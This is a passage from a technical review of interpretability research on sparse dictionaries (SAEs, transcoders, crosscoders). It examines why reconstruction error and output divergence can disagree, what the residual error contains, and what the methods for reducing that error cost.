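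The correction brought the neurons' KL divergence on Gemma 3 4B below that of the transcoders, but their FVU remained substantially higher. Adding further terms, such as a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, reduced FVU but not KL divergence. Corrected neurons also had lower KL divergence than transcoders in the other models tested, though the difference in FVU was less consistent. In the comparison across models, the transcoders' FVU falls between that of the simple correction and that of the version with the direct path, which implies that the direct-path version reconstructs better than the transcoders.

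The gradient expansion shows how a worse reconstruction can give a better output. With $g = (2, 0.1)$ as before, an error of (0.01, 0.3) has nine times the squared length of (0.1, 0), but it changes the output by 0.05 instead of 0.2. A correction trained partly on KL divergence can learn to be accurate in the directions where the gradient is large and leave errors in other directions uncorrected.

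Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude more broadly that much of what transcoders learn only improves reconstruction and is irrelevant to the model's behavior. Their comparison does not fully establish this, because the neurons had a linear correction trained on KL divergence and there is no indication that the open transcoders received comparable training. Part of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training objective. Giving the transcoders the same correction would test this. The finding that FVU and KL divergence can rank two methods in opposite order does not depend on that test.

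Earlier work at Anthropic tested neurons without the correction used in 2026, which explains why its findings seem to contradict this result. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that thresholded neurons were worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and KL divergence at any given sparsity. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this on Gemma 3 4B with uncorrected neurons. Zeroing thousands of small neuron values removes a contribution that the later layers depend on, and a linear map can evidently restore enough of it to bring the output close to the original model's. The 2025 comparison thus still holds for uncorrected neurons, but it does not show that neurons are a poor basis for a replacement model.

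Transcoders can still be useful to a reader despite the 2026 result. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases on Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of them, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. This does not establish whether the original model relies on such specific features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether it does.

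### Which transcoder features match the MLP

A transcoder feature is called a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both align with those of a single MLP neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active far more often than the rest. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 8.9% of the dictionary and 63.8% of feature activations. In the 27B model, the shares are 37.1% and 82.8%. Early layers contain far fewer neuron features.

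Neuron features also affect behavior, at least in one well-studied case. In Llama 3.1 8B, a group of neurons in layer 18 performs much of the computation for addition, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match those neurons. Removing these features' contribution reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The remaining features are harder to tie to the model. One test is to train the transcoder again and check whether they reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. They called a feature stable if the other transcoder had a feature with closely matching encoder and decoder directions.

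| Transcoder | Stable features | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | at most 13,000 |

Among the TopK transcoders, roughly half or more of the stable features are neuron features, and about 98% of the features in the largest dictionary do not reappear. By contrast, the JumpReLU transcoder has more than 50,000 stable features that match no single neuron, which Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain. The claim that transcoders reliably learn only neuron features therefore applies to their TopK training, not to transcoders in general.

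Two dictionaries can have about the same reconstruction error and contain very different features, depending on their starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski started training transcoders with encoder directions copied from neurons, plus some noise. This raised the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%. These transcoders reached the same training loss as ordinary ones, and sooner.

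The other test uses the Jacobian, the matrix that records how each output of the MLP changes with each of its inputs. For a transcoder with active features $A$, encoder directions $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$, it is

$$J_{TC} = \sum_{i \in A} d_i\, e_i^{\top},$$

so one can calculate what any group of features contributes to it. (Here $e_i$ is a direction, not an error.) The cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's own Jacobian is 1 when they agree up to scale.

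A transcoder can have a perfect reconstruction and a completely wrong Jacobian. For example, an MLP might have two inputs that are always equal in the training text, and output the first. A transcoder that outputs the second has an FVU of zero on that text, but its Jacobian is (0, 1) while the MLP's is (1, 0), so their similarity is zero. If an error in an earlier layer raises only the first input by 0.1, the MLP's output rises by 0.1 and the transcoder's does not change. Such a mismatch can matter in a replacement model even if each transcoder reconstructs well on normal activations.

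On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Neuron features alone reached the same value, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, the thresholded neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders without any correction. The neurons also came close to the best possible score for a matrix with that many components, so sparsity alone does not explain the transcoders' low score.

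These were JumpReLU transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. If they resemble the JumpReLU transcoder in the seed test, they contain many features that recur across training runs but contribute little to the MLP's Jacobian. Recurrence would then be poor evidence that the model uses a feature.

The Jacobian test covers only very small changes around activations that occur in ordinary text, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions. They studied base models with one transcoder per layer, and did only a preliminary analysis of two open cross-layer transcoders. In those two, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were also the least similar to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the original computation.

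### Comparisons across many dictionaries

Two other studies from 2026 found almost no correlation between reconstruction error and behavior across a set of dictionaries. But neither study measured the damage from leaving the error out.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) study whether the effects of single SAE features are additive. For each prompt, they remove random subsets of the 16 most active features from the activation and record a behavior, such as the difference between the scores of a correct and an incorrect next token. They use 256 of these subsets to fit a model that adds up a fixed effect for each feature, and test it on 128 others.

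According to the gradient expansion, this additive model is exact if $f$ is linear over the activations tested, because each feature then contributes its own term. Curvature adds terms that depend on two features at once. In line with this, Ma and colleagues found that halving the size of each removed contribution brought the response closer to additive in eight of nine settings. Adding an effect for every pair of features also improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behavior they tested.

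The comparison with reconstruction used six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B and three behaviors: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming the recipient in a sentence about giving. Each behavior yielded 1,800 measurements across the six SAEs. Sign error is the share of subsets for which the additive model predicts a change in the wrong direction. Selection regret is how far the additive model's top-ranked subset falls short of the best one.

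| Rank correlation with | Sign error | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| FVU on the prompt | −0.11 to −0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Variance the additive model leaves unexplained | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.24 |

FVU is almost no help here in predicting where the additive predictions go wrong. The higher correlations in the second row are weaker evidence than they look, because all these quantities measure failures of the same additive fit on the same test subsets.

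The larger limitation is that Ma and colleagues leave the reconstruction error in the activation throughout. With all 16 features present, the model receives exactly its original activation, whatever the SAE's FVU. They chose this so that every SAE would refer to the same original behavior, which suits their question, but it also means that a poor reconstruction cannot directly harm the output. The low correlation indicates that better reconstruction does not make feature effects easier to add up, but it does not measure how much the missing part affects the output.

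Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, trained 48 crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries that encode the activations of two related models together. The models were Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. The crosscoders varied in size, in the number of active features and in whether some features belonged to only one model. The researchers ran the tool-trained model on reconstructed activations, leaving out the error, and counted how often it named a suitable tool on 100 new prompts.

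All 48 reconstructions improved the score, raising it from 19% to 50.1% on average. Like ScopeSAE's, these reconstructions did better than the original. The correlation between a crosscoder's training error and the gain was 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.36). The largest gain, 64 percentage points, and the smallest, 7, both came from crosscoders with 8,192 features, 160 of them active.

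Shportko and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction may discard noise and keep the features that matter most for calling tools. But any gain makes forecasts of the original model less accurate, so a crosscoder that raised the score to 83% misrepresented the model's tool use more than one that raised it to 26%. Because every change was a gain, the size of the gain can roughly measure how far the behavior departed from the original model's, and training error did not predict that size.

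This reading is limited because the score counts successes over all prompts and does not show on which prompts the model's choice changed. The training error covers both models and includes general web text, so it may differ from the error on the tool prompts. The sweep used one pair of models and one task, and its confidence interval includes a modest positive correlation. A sharper test would splice in many dictionaries, one at a time, at the same layer without adding the error back, and compare each one's FVU with its KL divergence on the same prompts.

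## What the error contains

Whether a better dictionary could remove the error depends on what the error contains. Part of it may be features that a larger dictionary would learn. Another part may be structure that a sparse sum of features cannot represent. The dictionary may also inaccurately represent features it has already learned.

Engels and colleagues put these possibilities into a simple model, in work that appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in reviewed form in April 2025. They assume that an activation is a sum of $n$ features, each with a direction $y_i$ and a strength $w_i$ that is usually zero, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. They also assume that a dictionary of $m$ features learns the $m$ most common ones, with slightly wrong directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation then leaves

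$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m} (w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

Introduced error arises when the encoder activates the wrong features or gives them the wrong strengths, as with the shrinkage caused by L1 training. It also arises when the dictionary's feature directions are wrong. Shi and colleagues describe one source of wrong directions, called hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features merges correlated features into a single direction because this lowers its reconstruction error.

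The model has no separate term for features that need more than one dimension. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, and a dictionary has to represent points on that circle using fixed directions. If only one direction may be active at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave an average squared error of 5% of the squared length, and sixteen leave 1.3%. Two active features would remove the error, because two directions span the plane of the circle, but this would double the number of active features, which the sparsity constraint limits.

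### The floor in the scaling curves

If the error consisted only of features missing from the dictionary, it would approach zero as the dictionary grew. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the rate for an idealized case in which the $i$-th most common feature is active on a share of tokens proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and a dictionary of $N$ features learns the $N$ most common. The error from the remaining features then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

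Measured curves flatten instead. Gao and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results substantially better once they added a constant, which is the floor of about 0.2 in their formula for GPT-4. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to SAEs with about 60 active features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give it as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(m) = 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}.$$

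| Features in the dictionary | FVU from the fitted curve | Share of it due to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 60% |
| 131,000 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 85% |

According to this curve, making the dictionary about 60 times wider removes less than a third of the error.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant could come from unstructured noise in the activations. To see how noise behaves, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations. Shi and colleagues report exponents of about −0.04 for the noise and −0.26 for the real activations, so doubling the width lowers the error by about 3% for the noise and 16% for the real activations. A mixture of noise and features would therefore give a curve that falls and then flattens. Noise could explain the constant, but these results do not show that the activations contain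 any.

Curved features could make the error fall more slowly as the dictionary grows, even without noise. In a second version of Michaud and colleagues' model, each feature can use many dictionary directions, and its error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ directions cover it. Training divides $N$ directions among the features. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding directions for common features lowers the error more than learning rare ones, so the common features take up most of the dictionary. The total error then falls only as $N^{-\beta}$, and the number of features with at least one direction grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

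With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, a dictionary ten times larger covers only 5.4 times as many features, and its error falls by 21% instead of 68%. Over the range of widths that researchers can train, error that falls this slowly could look nearly constant. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single curved feature took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million directions that only 3 million features had a direction at all.

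They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. Their SAEs spread dozens of directions over an artificial circle, but when the distance from the center also varied, which may be more realistic, additional directions soon stopped helping. The floor for Gemma, like the one for GPT-4, is an extrapolation.

### Predicting the error from the activation

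A scaling curve gives only the total error at each width. To learn more about its contents, Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They used open SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. On 150,000 of these activations they fitted the matrix $B$ and offset $b$ that minimize

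$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx + b - e \rVert^2,$$

and they tested the predictions on the other 97,000.

If a dictionary is missing features, a linear regression on the activations can predict its reconstruction error. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the dictionary reconstructs the first two perfectly but has no feature for the third. The error is then always $(0, 0, x_3)$, and a matrix that keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero predicts it exactly.

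The error caused by an encoder's threshold is harder to predict linearly. Suppose a feature's true strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and the encoder sets every strength below 1 to zero. The error equals the strength below 1 and is zero above it. The best linear prediction from the strength explains only 20% of the variance in this error.

Across the SAEs tested, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. It explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features, as one would expect if absent features make up much of the predictable part of the error.

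Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages by finding the explained share of the variance for each coordinate, then averaging over coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that this average can differ from the explained share of the total variance. For example, if one coordinate of the error has a variance of 9 and is 90% predictable, and another has a variance of 1 and is 10% predictable, the average is 50%, but the regression explains 82% of the total variance.

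Shrinkage accounts for only part of the error that the regression predicts. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the true activations, and error from shrinkage points in the same direction as the activation. If the regression only reversed shrinkage, its predicted error would have a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the activation. Engels and colleagues found a value of about 0.5.

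### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression divides the error into two parts:

$$e_{lin} = Bx + b, \qquad e_{non} = e - e_{lin}.$$

Engels and colleagues call these the linear and nonlinear error. "Nonlinear" here means only that the best linear map failed to predict it. To measure how much of the activation remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction, they define

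$$\mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx + b\big),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the activation that the sum explains. If we take $R^2$ over all coordinates together, this is the average squared length of $e_{non}$ divided by the variance of the activations.

In an invented example, an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and 50% of its error is linearly predictable, so its nonlinear FVU is 0.15. A wider SAE has an FVU of 0.22, and only 32% of its error is linearly predictable. Its nonlinear FVU is also 0.15, so the extra width removed only linear error.

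This is roughly the pattern that Engels and colleagues found at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With L0 fixed, nonlinear FVU stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. It fell when more features were active. The pattern was less clear at layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, where nonlinear FVU declined somewhat with width, although few SAEs exist for these layers and the trend is uncertain.

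For the middle layers, Engels and colleagues reason that features missing from the dictionary must be in the linear error, since only that part shrinks as the dictionary learns more features. They then extrapolate the trends in total and nonlinear error beyond the widths they measured. The fitted floor for the total error is above the constant level of the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain at any width. In their model, this remainder comes from the dense part. Its estimated size depends on both extrapolations, and a small change in the fitted floor would change it considerably.

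### The length of the error

The length of the error was more predictable than the error vector. A linear regression from the activation to the squared length $\lVert e \rVert^2$ explained 70% to 95% of the variance across the main sets of SAEs, but did worse in the first few and last few layers. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the length from the token's identity, the number of active features, the activation's length and the model's loss. Outside the first few layers, each of these did much worse than the full activation.

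Anyone with the activation and the dictionary can compute the error directly, so this regression saves no work. Its result is interesting because squared length is not usually a linear function of a vector. It becomes one when the vector is a sum of orthogonal features that each have a fixed strength when active. With two such features of strengths 2 and 3, the possible nonzero vectors are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Their squared lengths are 4, 9 and 13, which equal their dot products with (2, 3). Engels and colleagues therefore treat a predictable length as a sign that a vector is a sparse sum of nearly orthogonal features.

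### Three tests of the split

Any regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder, so the split alone does not show that the two parts differ in kind. Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether they do.

They first applied the length regression to each part separately, for 329 SAEs. The squared length of the full activation was almost perfectly predictable. The length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains a smaller share of unlearned features. Some of this gap could come from the procedure itself, because the split assigns to the nonlinear error whatever is not a linear function of the activation.

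They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error, linear and nonlinear, using about 100 million tokens. The errors came from a 16,000-feature SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error reached 0.59. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a description of each of 1,000 features per SAE and used only that description to predict whether the feature was active on other texts. These predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the features from the linear error.

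Both differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small. Each SAE left more than half of its target unexplained, including the one trained on the part that supposedly holds the absent features. The test also used the errors of only one SAE, so it gives little idea of how much the gap would vary between layers or models.

The last test measured how each part of the error affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and recorded how much of the loss added by the reconstruction alone disappeared. They did this for all the layer-20 SAEs of Gemma 2 9B that had either about 60 active features or 16,000 features in total. Restoring either part removed a share of the added loss roughly proportional to that part's size, though perhaps slightly more for the linear error.

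A forecaster therefore cannot treat the nonlinear error as harmless noise. If it stays constant as dictionaries grow, the loss it causes should persist. The proportionality is consistent with the finding that errors of equal length can do unequal damage, because it concerns two large parts of the same error, averaged over many tokens, and the damage on a single token can be far from the average.

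### Why the split does not identify the contents

Predicting the linear error does not explain it. The regression returns a matrix with millions of entries, none of which corresponds to a concept a reader could check. Adding the predicted error to the reconstruction brings it closer to the true activation, but the added part is as hard to interpret as the activation itself.

It is also uncertain whether the two parts correspond to absent features and introduced error, because absent features can appear in the nonlinear error. Under superposition, a model can store two rarely active features in a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative ones, so the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. A dictionary that has learned only the first feature can recover it almost perfectly with a ReLU encoder, and its error is $-f_2$. If the two features are independent and equally variable, the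 best linear prediction of this error explains only half of its variance. The other half would count as nonlinear error, although almost all of it comes from the absent feature.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates the parts cleanly only if the absent features and the dense part lie in a subspace orthogonal to the learned features. Otherwise, nonlinear error is an upper bound on introduced error. That bound holds only if no linear map can predict any of the introduced error, but in the threshold example above, a linear map can predict some of it.

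They tested the method on artificial data whose contents they controlled. They started with SAE reconstructions, which are sparse sums by construction, and removed features from the dictionary. They added Gaussian noise either to the activation, to imitate a dense part, or to the new reconstruction, to imitate error introduced by the SAE.

| Correlation with | Estimated dense part | Estimated introduced error |
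|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the reconstruction | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method failed a second check, on sums of random vectors drawn from 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. The share of variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together changed with the number of missing features, and was lowest when an intermediate number was missing. The method thus detected nonlinear error in data that had no dense part and no introduced error. Engels and colleagues note that random vectors are a poor imitation of real activations, but the failure means that their model alone does not imply a constant nonlinear FVU, which also depends on how the features are arranged.

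Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the features that had no close match in the smaller dictionary lowered its squared error by about 10%. Missing features, at least those of the kind the larger dictionary had learned, therefore accounted for a modest part of the error.

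Introduced error can be much larger. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), also reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the data were sparse sums of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each dictionary had 3,200 features. The data therefore had no dense structure, and each dictionary had room for every true feature. JumpReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries still left about 29% to 33% of the variance unexplained, and at most 9% of the true directions had a close match. Many real SAEs have errors this large, so an error of this size is not evidence of dense structure. In one setting, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the directions, which indicates that the errors came from the training method rather than the data.

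The test also casts doubt on the assumption that a dictionary learns the $m$ most common features. When some features were much more frequent than others, the few directions that the dictionaries recovered mostly belonged to common features. But a dictionary can evidently explain about 70% of the variance even when most of its directions match no true feature. The encoder's choice of features is probably not the main cause of nonlinear error in Gemma, because a better search for active features left that error almost unchanged. Wrong directions in the dictionary could still be a cause.

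### The same tokens stay hard

Larger and smaller SAEs mostly have their largest errors on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active features. For each pair, they fitted a single number $c$ across all tokens to bring $c\,\lVert e_{small} \rVert^2$ as close as possible to $\lVert e_{large} \rVert^2$. This predicted the size of the larger SAE's errors well, although less so as the difference in width grew.

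On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error became shorter as SAE width increased, while the nonlinear error on each token kept about the same length. Including the length of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error in the prediction also reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%. Both results fit the view that part of the error is specific to particular tokens and remains as the SAE gets wider.

A forecaster can use a small dictionary to find out where a large one will reconstruct poorly, before anyone trains the large one. A wider dictionary may lower the average FVU without making forecasts much more precise for the kinds of text on which small dictionaries do badly.

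### Later evidence for dense and curved structure

Engels and colleagues assumed the dense part of their model. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give evidence that activations do contain dense signals. They studied dense SAE features, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were side effects of training. They removed the subspace spanned by these features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the activations.

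Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which lets the SAE represent the positive and negative halves of a single line. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. When Sun and colleagues removed this pair, the entropy fell. A reconstruction that left out such a signal could change the model's confidence on a large share of tokens, and a forecast of the model's probabilities would be wrong in the same direction each time.

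These findings support the existence of dense structure but do not confirm the split. Sun and colleagues studied dense features that SAEs had learned, so these features are part of the reconstruction, not the error. Each pair also lies along a single line, while the earlier model defines the dense part as something that a few directions cannot capture. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

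According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five types of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B and found that many features together cover each curved structure. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more of these features, far beyond the number of dimensions the structure occupies. This is closer to the spreading that Michaud and colleagues feared than to their more hopeful result on artificial data, though it doesn't show how many rare features the dictionaries miss as a result.

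Neither study repeats the regression of Engels and colleagues, which separates linear from nonlinear error, and curved features can contribute to either. If a dictionary left out a circle entirely, the missing part would lie in a fixed plane, and a linear map could predict it. If the dictionary covered the circle with a few directions, the error would vanish at each of them and grow in between, a pattern no linear map can predict. The error from the same circle would therefore shift from linear to nonlinear as the dictionary learned to approximate it.

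## Ways to make the error smaller, and what each costs

Several methods reduce reconstruction error, but they do not all improve the same measure. Most also make the features harder to interpret or increase the compute needed for training. The easiest to try do not require a new kind of dictionary.

### Wider dictionaries and more active features

Widening the dictionary at the same L0 lowers FVU toward the floor in the scaling curves and also improves the output. Gao and colleagues found that when only the width varies, KL divergence and added loss each follow a power law in the squared error. A practitioner can therefore train a few small dictionaries, fit the curve and estimate the KL divergence of a larger one. FVU is a useful guide here because the dictionaries share a training method and an L0. The relation did not hold when Gao and colleagues changed $k$ on an already trained dictionary.

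Features also become narrower as dictionaries grow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features for "during" seemed to become less general in larger CLTs. An explanation based on one prompt may therefore rely on features that are inactive on another, even if the model does the same thing on both.

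Raising L0 also lowers the error. In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, as a baseline for their own method. FVU fell from about 18% to 10% as the number of active features per layer rose from 40 to 320.

Raising L0, the number of features active on each token, makes the error smaller but leaves more features to read, and each feature may be less clear. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested how well a language model's descriptions of features predict where those features are active, using SAEs for the MLPs of Pythia-160M. When L0 doubled from 32 to 64, the loss increase caused by splicing the SAEs' reconstructions into the model fell from 1.10% to 0.79%, but the accuracy of the predictions also fell, from 70.2% to 67.2%.

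### A better search for active features

When directions overlap, an SAE's encoder can get the feature strengths wrong. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the activation is (2, 1). The activation's dot products with these directions are 2, 2.2 and 1. If the encoder uses the two largest as strengths, the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.76, 1.32), which counts the overlap between the two directions twice. With strengths of about 0.67 and 1.67, the same two features reconstruct the activation exactly, up to rounding. Training reduces this double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

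Gradient pursuit replaces the encoder with a search and leaves the dictionary's directions unchanged. At each step, it adds the feature that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, then adjusts the strengths of all the features chosen so far.

Engels and colleagues applied this search to SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the same number of active features per token as the original encoder. FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. They suspect that the search mostly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. They did not report how the search affected the model's output.

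The search is slow for such a small gain. With 60 active features, it compares the remainder with the whole dictionary about 60 times per token, while an encoder compares its input with the dictionary once. The search is also unsuitable for transcoders, because it needs the MLP's output, which a transcoder has to predict.

### Predicting the error from earlier dictionaries

Dictionaries for earlier parts of the model may contain information that a later one misses. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They took SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the preceding residual stream, and fitted a linear map from each SAE's reconstruction to the layer 20 error. These maps predicted 6 to 10% of the total error and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

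This correction is easier to interpret than one fitted to the raw activation, because it gives each earlier feature a fixed contribution to the later error. Researchers analyzing a circuit could then trace up to about a tenth of the error back to named features, but each of those features would gain many small connections.

The raw activation linearly predicts about half of this SAE's error, far more than any earlier reconstruction does, so the earlier dictionaries probably leave out much of the same information as this one.

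### Training on the output

The methods so far reduce the error in the activation. End-to-end training instead adjusts the dictionary to keep the model's output the same. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, spliced the SAE into the model at every training step and minimized

$$\mathrm{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

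which has no term for the squared error of the reconstruction. A second version adds a penalty on the activations at later layers,

$$\mathrm{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \beta \sum_{j>\ell} \lVert \hat{x}^{(j)} - x^{(j)} \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE and $\hat{x}^{(j)}$ is the activation that the spliced model produces at layer $j$.

On GPT-2 small, both versions had less than 45% of the added loss of an ordinary SAE with the same L0. Braun and colleagues also compared three SAEs at layer 6 with similar added loss:

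| Training target | L0 | Features in use | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step runs the language model with the SAE in place. The extra time alone does not explain the gain, because ordinary SAEs hardly improved when Braun and colleagues doubled the training data or made the SAEs two-thirds wider.

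### How a better output match can hide a worse explanation

A dictionary trained only to match the model's output can lower KL divergence by getting the later layers to produce the same answer in a different way. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a mention of France, the second represents a request for a capital, and later layers add the two to score "Paris". The activation (2, 1) and its reconstruction (3, 0) both give a score of 3, so the reconstruction causes no KL divergence, but its whole score comes from the France coordinate. Removing the second coordinate lowers the original model's score to 2, while the reconstruction implies that the score would stay at 3.

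Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small. The SAE trained only on the output had almost the same added loss as the ordinary one, but the activations at every later layer were much further from the original model's. Its features also changed with the random starting weights. The penalty on later activations largely fixed the first problem, making errors in late layers about as small as with an ordinary SAE while keeping L0 much lower. The reconstruction at layer 6 itself remained worse, partly because this version can drop content that the later layers do not use.

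Braun and colleagues argue for training on the output because a good explanation should account for more of the model's performance. That is reasonable for predicting next-token probabilities on ordinary text, but it is not enough for predicting what happens when part of the computation changes. Added loss doesn't measure whether the spliced model computes its answer in a different way from the original.

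Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, compared training on KL divergence alone with training on KL divergence plus squared error. The two led to nearly the same loss on new text, but the KL-only version had a much larger squared error, so there is little reason to leave squared error out of training.

Karvonen also compared end-to-end SAEs with ordinary ones on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful SAE features are. The end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on several tests, although their loss was similar to that of SAEs given only a short final phase of output training. One of these tests measures whether editing features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language. Karvonen suggests that the end-to-end SAEs may have done worse because they were trained on tokens in text order instead of shuffled,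 or because their features are closer to the model's own computation but harder to read. If the second explanation is right, the lower scores are not evidence that end-to-end SAEs are less faithful.

### A short fine-tune

Full end-to-end training is expensive partly because researchers cannot save the activations once and reuse them. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, it can require up to 48 times as much compute to collect activations. His alternative is to train on squared error for most of the run and use the output only at the end, with the loss

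$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big).$$

For each batch, he sets $\alpha$ to the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so that the two terms are the same size. Without this adjustment, one term could be 50 to 1,000 times the other, depending on the model and layer.

On Gemma 2 2B, training end-to-end for only the last 25 million of 500 million tokens reduced added loss by 20 to 50%. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, this matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and had not finished converging. On SAEBench, ReLU dictionaries improved on the city test but got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK dictionaries changed less, getting worse on the city test and better at removing the cue.

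Much of the loss that the fine-tune removes appears to have a simple cause. A rank-2 update, which changes the SAE's weights along only two directions, captured more than half of the fine-tune's benefit. A small linear map after the SAE captured about 60%, much as a linear correction helped thresholded neurons. Combining the map with the fine-tune gave little further benefit, so these methods seem to correct the same mistake. Half or more of the added loss remains afterwards.

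*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) instead adapts the language model to a fixed SAE. Karvonen's fine-tune did slightly better than adapting all of the model's layers. Adapting the model has a more basic drawback for a forecaster, because the SAE then describes the modified model rather than the one whose behavior the forecaster wants to predict.

### Linear skip connections in transcoders

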